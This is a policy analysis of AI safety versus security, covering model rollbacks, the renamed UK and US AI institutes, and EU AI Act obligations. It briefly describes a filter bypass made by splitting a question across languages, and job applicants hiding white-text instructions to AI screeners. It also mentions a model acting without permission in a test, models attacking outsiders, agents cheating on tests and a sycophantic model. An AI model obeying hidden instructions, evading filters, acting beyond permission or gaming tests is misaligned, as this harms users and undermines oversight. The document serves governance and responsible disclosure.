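Developers can withdraw a bad update from a hosted model much faster than doctors can change the firmware in pacemakers. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on its own servers, without asking each user to install anything. But unlike the pacemaker patients, individual ChatGPT users could not choose whether to receive the update. Businesses can have a similar problem when a developer replaces the version of a model they tested their product with. If the developer keeps the old version available for some time, they can test the new one before switching.

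Rolling back a model can also restore old weaknesses. A pacemaker that reloads its previous firmware is again open to attack, and a model loses any security improvement that came with a withdrawn update. Developers could avoid this by releasing security fixes separately from other changes, though they would then have more versions to test.

Users may resist when a developer retires a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days it restored the model for paying customers. An old model may also be part of a newer model's safeguards. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5's filters diverted, so Anthropic could not retire Opus 4.8 without first testing another model in that role.

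In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This lets researchers return to an old model if someone later finds a fault in it or wants to know when a behaviour first appeared. But Anthropic must also protect those weights from theft long after it retires the models.

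## How government institutes and EU law combine the two aims

The FDA treats cybersecurity as part of a medical device's safety and reviews both. Oversight of general AI models is less settled. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 and removed "safety" from their names in 2025. The institutes test models by agreement with the developers. The European Union instead passed a law that makes the company behind an AI system responsible for both its safety and its security.

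### Britain drops "safety" from the name

The British institute began with a broad remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put both safety and security in scope and listed four subjects for its first tests:

- abilities that malicious people could misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and manipulation
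- how well safeguards and the protection of model weights hold up
- loss of control, the danger that people can no longer constrain a system.

The institute was not a regulator. It would not declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release it.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

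Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are in tension with the 2023 plan, which included tests for bias and discrimination. Freedom of speech, however, was not on the plan's list of test subjects, so the government was ruling out something the institute had not set out to test.

Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He thought it matched what the public expected of the institute, and he wrote that other parts of his department were already working on bias. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. This arrangement works only while someone else covers bias. In July 2026 the government dissolved Kyle's former department,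 and the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

Some coverage exaggerated the change. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech, which Kyle's letter contradicts. Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, made a more careful criticism in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. He doubted that anyone could neatly sort problems into bias, content and security, and feared that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. But he did not expect the new names to change much, because he thought earlier government efforts had been largely ineffective.

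### The American institute changes its name twice

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A central complaint in his announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

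CAISI's tasks include helping industry write voluntary standards and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems, checks adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and opposes foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. The list omits bias, effects on society and loss of control. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, although the incidents of 2026 showed that American models can also attack outsiders without permission.

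Supporters emphasised continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the "continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to hold AI systems to national security standards but no longer let those standards limit innovators.

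In 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the list from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's remit therefore seems to have stayed the same, which suggests that a new name is weak evidence of a change in an institute's work.

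### Whether the work followed the name

The British institute's publications are better evidence. The AI Security Institute lists 25 posts on its website from the year or so before the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. Sorting them by main subject, using their titles and summaries, gives these counts:

| Main subject | Before (25 posts, about 12 months) | After (72 posts, about 20 months) |
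|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control, including misbehaviour and oversight | 2 | 17 |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Wider effects on society | 1 | 3 |

The remaining posts are mostly about testing methods, software tools, partnerships, biology and safeguards. They include a May 2024 post that covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities together, so the table understates the early work on cyber.

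Judging by its posts, the institute did not narrow its published work to security in the ordinary sense. The share of posts on cyber ability rose from 4% to about 13%, which fits the new name, but the share on loss of control, a safety subject, rose from 8% to 24%. The institute also kept studying how models influence people, with posts on political persuasion, sycophancy and whether chatbots misinform voters. Its work on social effects included a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

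No title or summary from either period mentions bias or discrimination, so the renaming dropped a subject that the institute had planned to cover but had hardly begun to write about. It may still have prevented later work on the subject, but a list of publications cannot show this.

A post about a new partnership counts the same as a post about a year of experiments. The list also leaves out unpublished tests, and governments have good reason to keep some results about weapons secret. The counts cannot show what caused the changes. Models became much better at hacking over the same period, so the institute would probably have written more about hacking even if it had kept its old name. Two of the 17 posts on loss of control are about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without permission during one of the institute's tests.

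UK government spending also reflects both aims. The first grant fund after the renaming offered up to £200,000 per project for preventing misuse and protecting critical industries, and also for "oversight and control" of capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. By February 2026, a separate programme for alignment research had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects.

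The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also used the institute's security research in a political argument about safety. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that he relied on the institute's measurements of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. He also had an unpublished result. GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 of computing, although the testers had expected the test to last for months. The institute published this the day after he spoke, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

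There is less evidence for the American centre. NIST's list of 2026 output includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation. Both evaluations fit the instruction to examine foreign systems. But the centre has also published research on AI agents that cheat in tests, an alignment problem that is not on its task list.

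### Testing by invitation

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt that access.

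Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access to models. For example, it could help set requirements for private British testing firms and do more research on how to verify claims about AI. That would protect it against another interruption, but private firms would also need access to the models they test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements, most of which fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the European market. The provider must deal with both safety and security.

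#### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured.

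Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become part of future inputs. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change what the system does. The article lists several methods of attack, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

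Article 15 thus covers both accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues measured a conflict between the two, in which making models more resistant to altered pictures made them less accurate on ordinary ones. The article sets no minimum for either. It also covers bias and cyberattacks in neighbouring paragraphs, whereas the British government assigned them to different bodies.

#### Article 55 and the most capable models

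Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from Article 55.

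A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the "Safety and Security" chapter.

That chapter always requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bias is not one of them, although companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The EU's priorities for the most capable models are therefore close to those of the renamed British institute.

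The chapter also connects the two aims directly. Safety measures must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The company must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and it must consider its own employees as a possible threat. It need not protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

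#### Dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not change the starting date for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, for new models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Article 55, for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
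| The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Article 15, for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, so no enforcement decisions show how strictly authorities will interpret "appropriate".

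### What the rules say about conflicts

The EU AI Act does not give either safety or security priority over the other. Article 9, on risk management for high-risk systems, comes closest to addressing a conflict between them. It requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to achieve "an appropriate balance" between the measures that meet them. The residual risk left after those measures must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

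When a program ranks job applications, some applicants hide instructions to it in their documents, in white text that a person would not see. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications contain such text, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Rejecting everything the filter flags would turn away 90 cheats and 99 honest applicants. Without the filter, cheats may take places from better candidates.

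Article 9 sets no limit on how many honest applicants a provider may turn away to stop one cheat. But it requires the provider to judge the two risks separately, so success against cheats cannot justify an unlimited number of wrongful rejections. A better design would send the 189 flagged applications to a person, who could check for hidden text. The employer would pay for the extra time, but fewer honest applicants would be rejected.

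The code of practice deals with some conflicts between safety and security by limiting access to information. For example, it requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' reasoning traces where these exist. To limit leaks, a company can let evaluators use the model through an API or on the company's own hardware. The requirement does not apply to models that are no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

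The code allows a company to remove details from published documents if they would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators allow similar redactions. Readers have good reason to treat the two grounds differently, because an attacker can exploit a gap in a filter, while a commercial secret may only help a competitor. The code does not require the company to say which ground applies to each removal.

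### A safety report that would reveal a weakness

Suppose a company that has signed the code is about to release a model covered by Article 55. Its testers find that splitting a question across three languages gets past the biology filter for 6 of 50 forbidden questions. An honest report on the model has to include this result, but a detailed account would teach readers how to bypass the filter.

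**Deciding whether to release.** The company must first compare the risk with criteria it set earlier, adding a margin for uncertainty. The margin matters here because six successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. If the answers would really help someone build a weapon, the company must repair the filter or restrict the model before release. If they contain little beyond what textbooks offer, it may judge the risk acceptable. The company must make this decision even if it warns the public.

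The company gives the full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. It may take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. It cannot leave the weakness out of this version on the grounds that disclosure is dangerous. In return, the Act requires officials to keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. Sending the report still creates another copy that could be stolen, so the company should use a secure channel.

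The code requires a public summary only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms. The company could leave out any mention of languages and write only that testers got past the biology filter in a minority of attempts and that it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Researchers would learn that the filter is imperfect, and attackers would get little information they could use.

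The permission to remove details does not cover false statements, such as a claim in the summary that the filter had withstood every test. Between these extremes, the company chooses the wording. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but outsiders cannot.

Companies that build products on the model may want to add their own filter, and the Act entitles them to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider could advise them to check requests that mix languages, but if it has thousands of customers, this advice is almost public. It might therefore repair the filter first, or warn only the customers whose products deal with biology.

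Suppose a new filter blocks the method three weeks later. The detail would then be less useful for attacking this model and more useful to other developers, whose filters might have the same gap. Attackers could try it on those filters too, so the company should warn the other developers privately before publishing it. The code sets no deadline for restoring what a company removed from its summary.

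The established practice in software security is for a researcher who finds a flaw to report it privately to the maker, and usually to publish it after a repair or an agreed deadline. In 2025 the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is deciding when a repair is complete, since a filter that blocks one mixture of languages may miss another.

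If someone uses the method before the repair and a person dies as a result, then under the code, the company has ten days from learning that its model was involved to report the death to the AI Office. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights. These reports go to officials, so the model's users may not learn of the weakness unless the company or the AI Office tells them.
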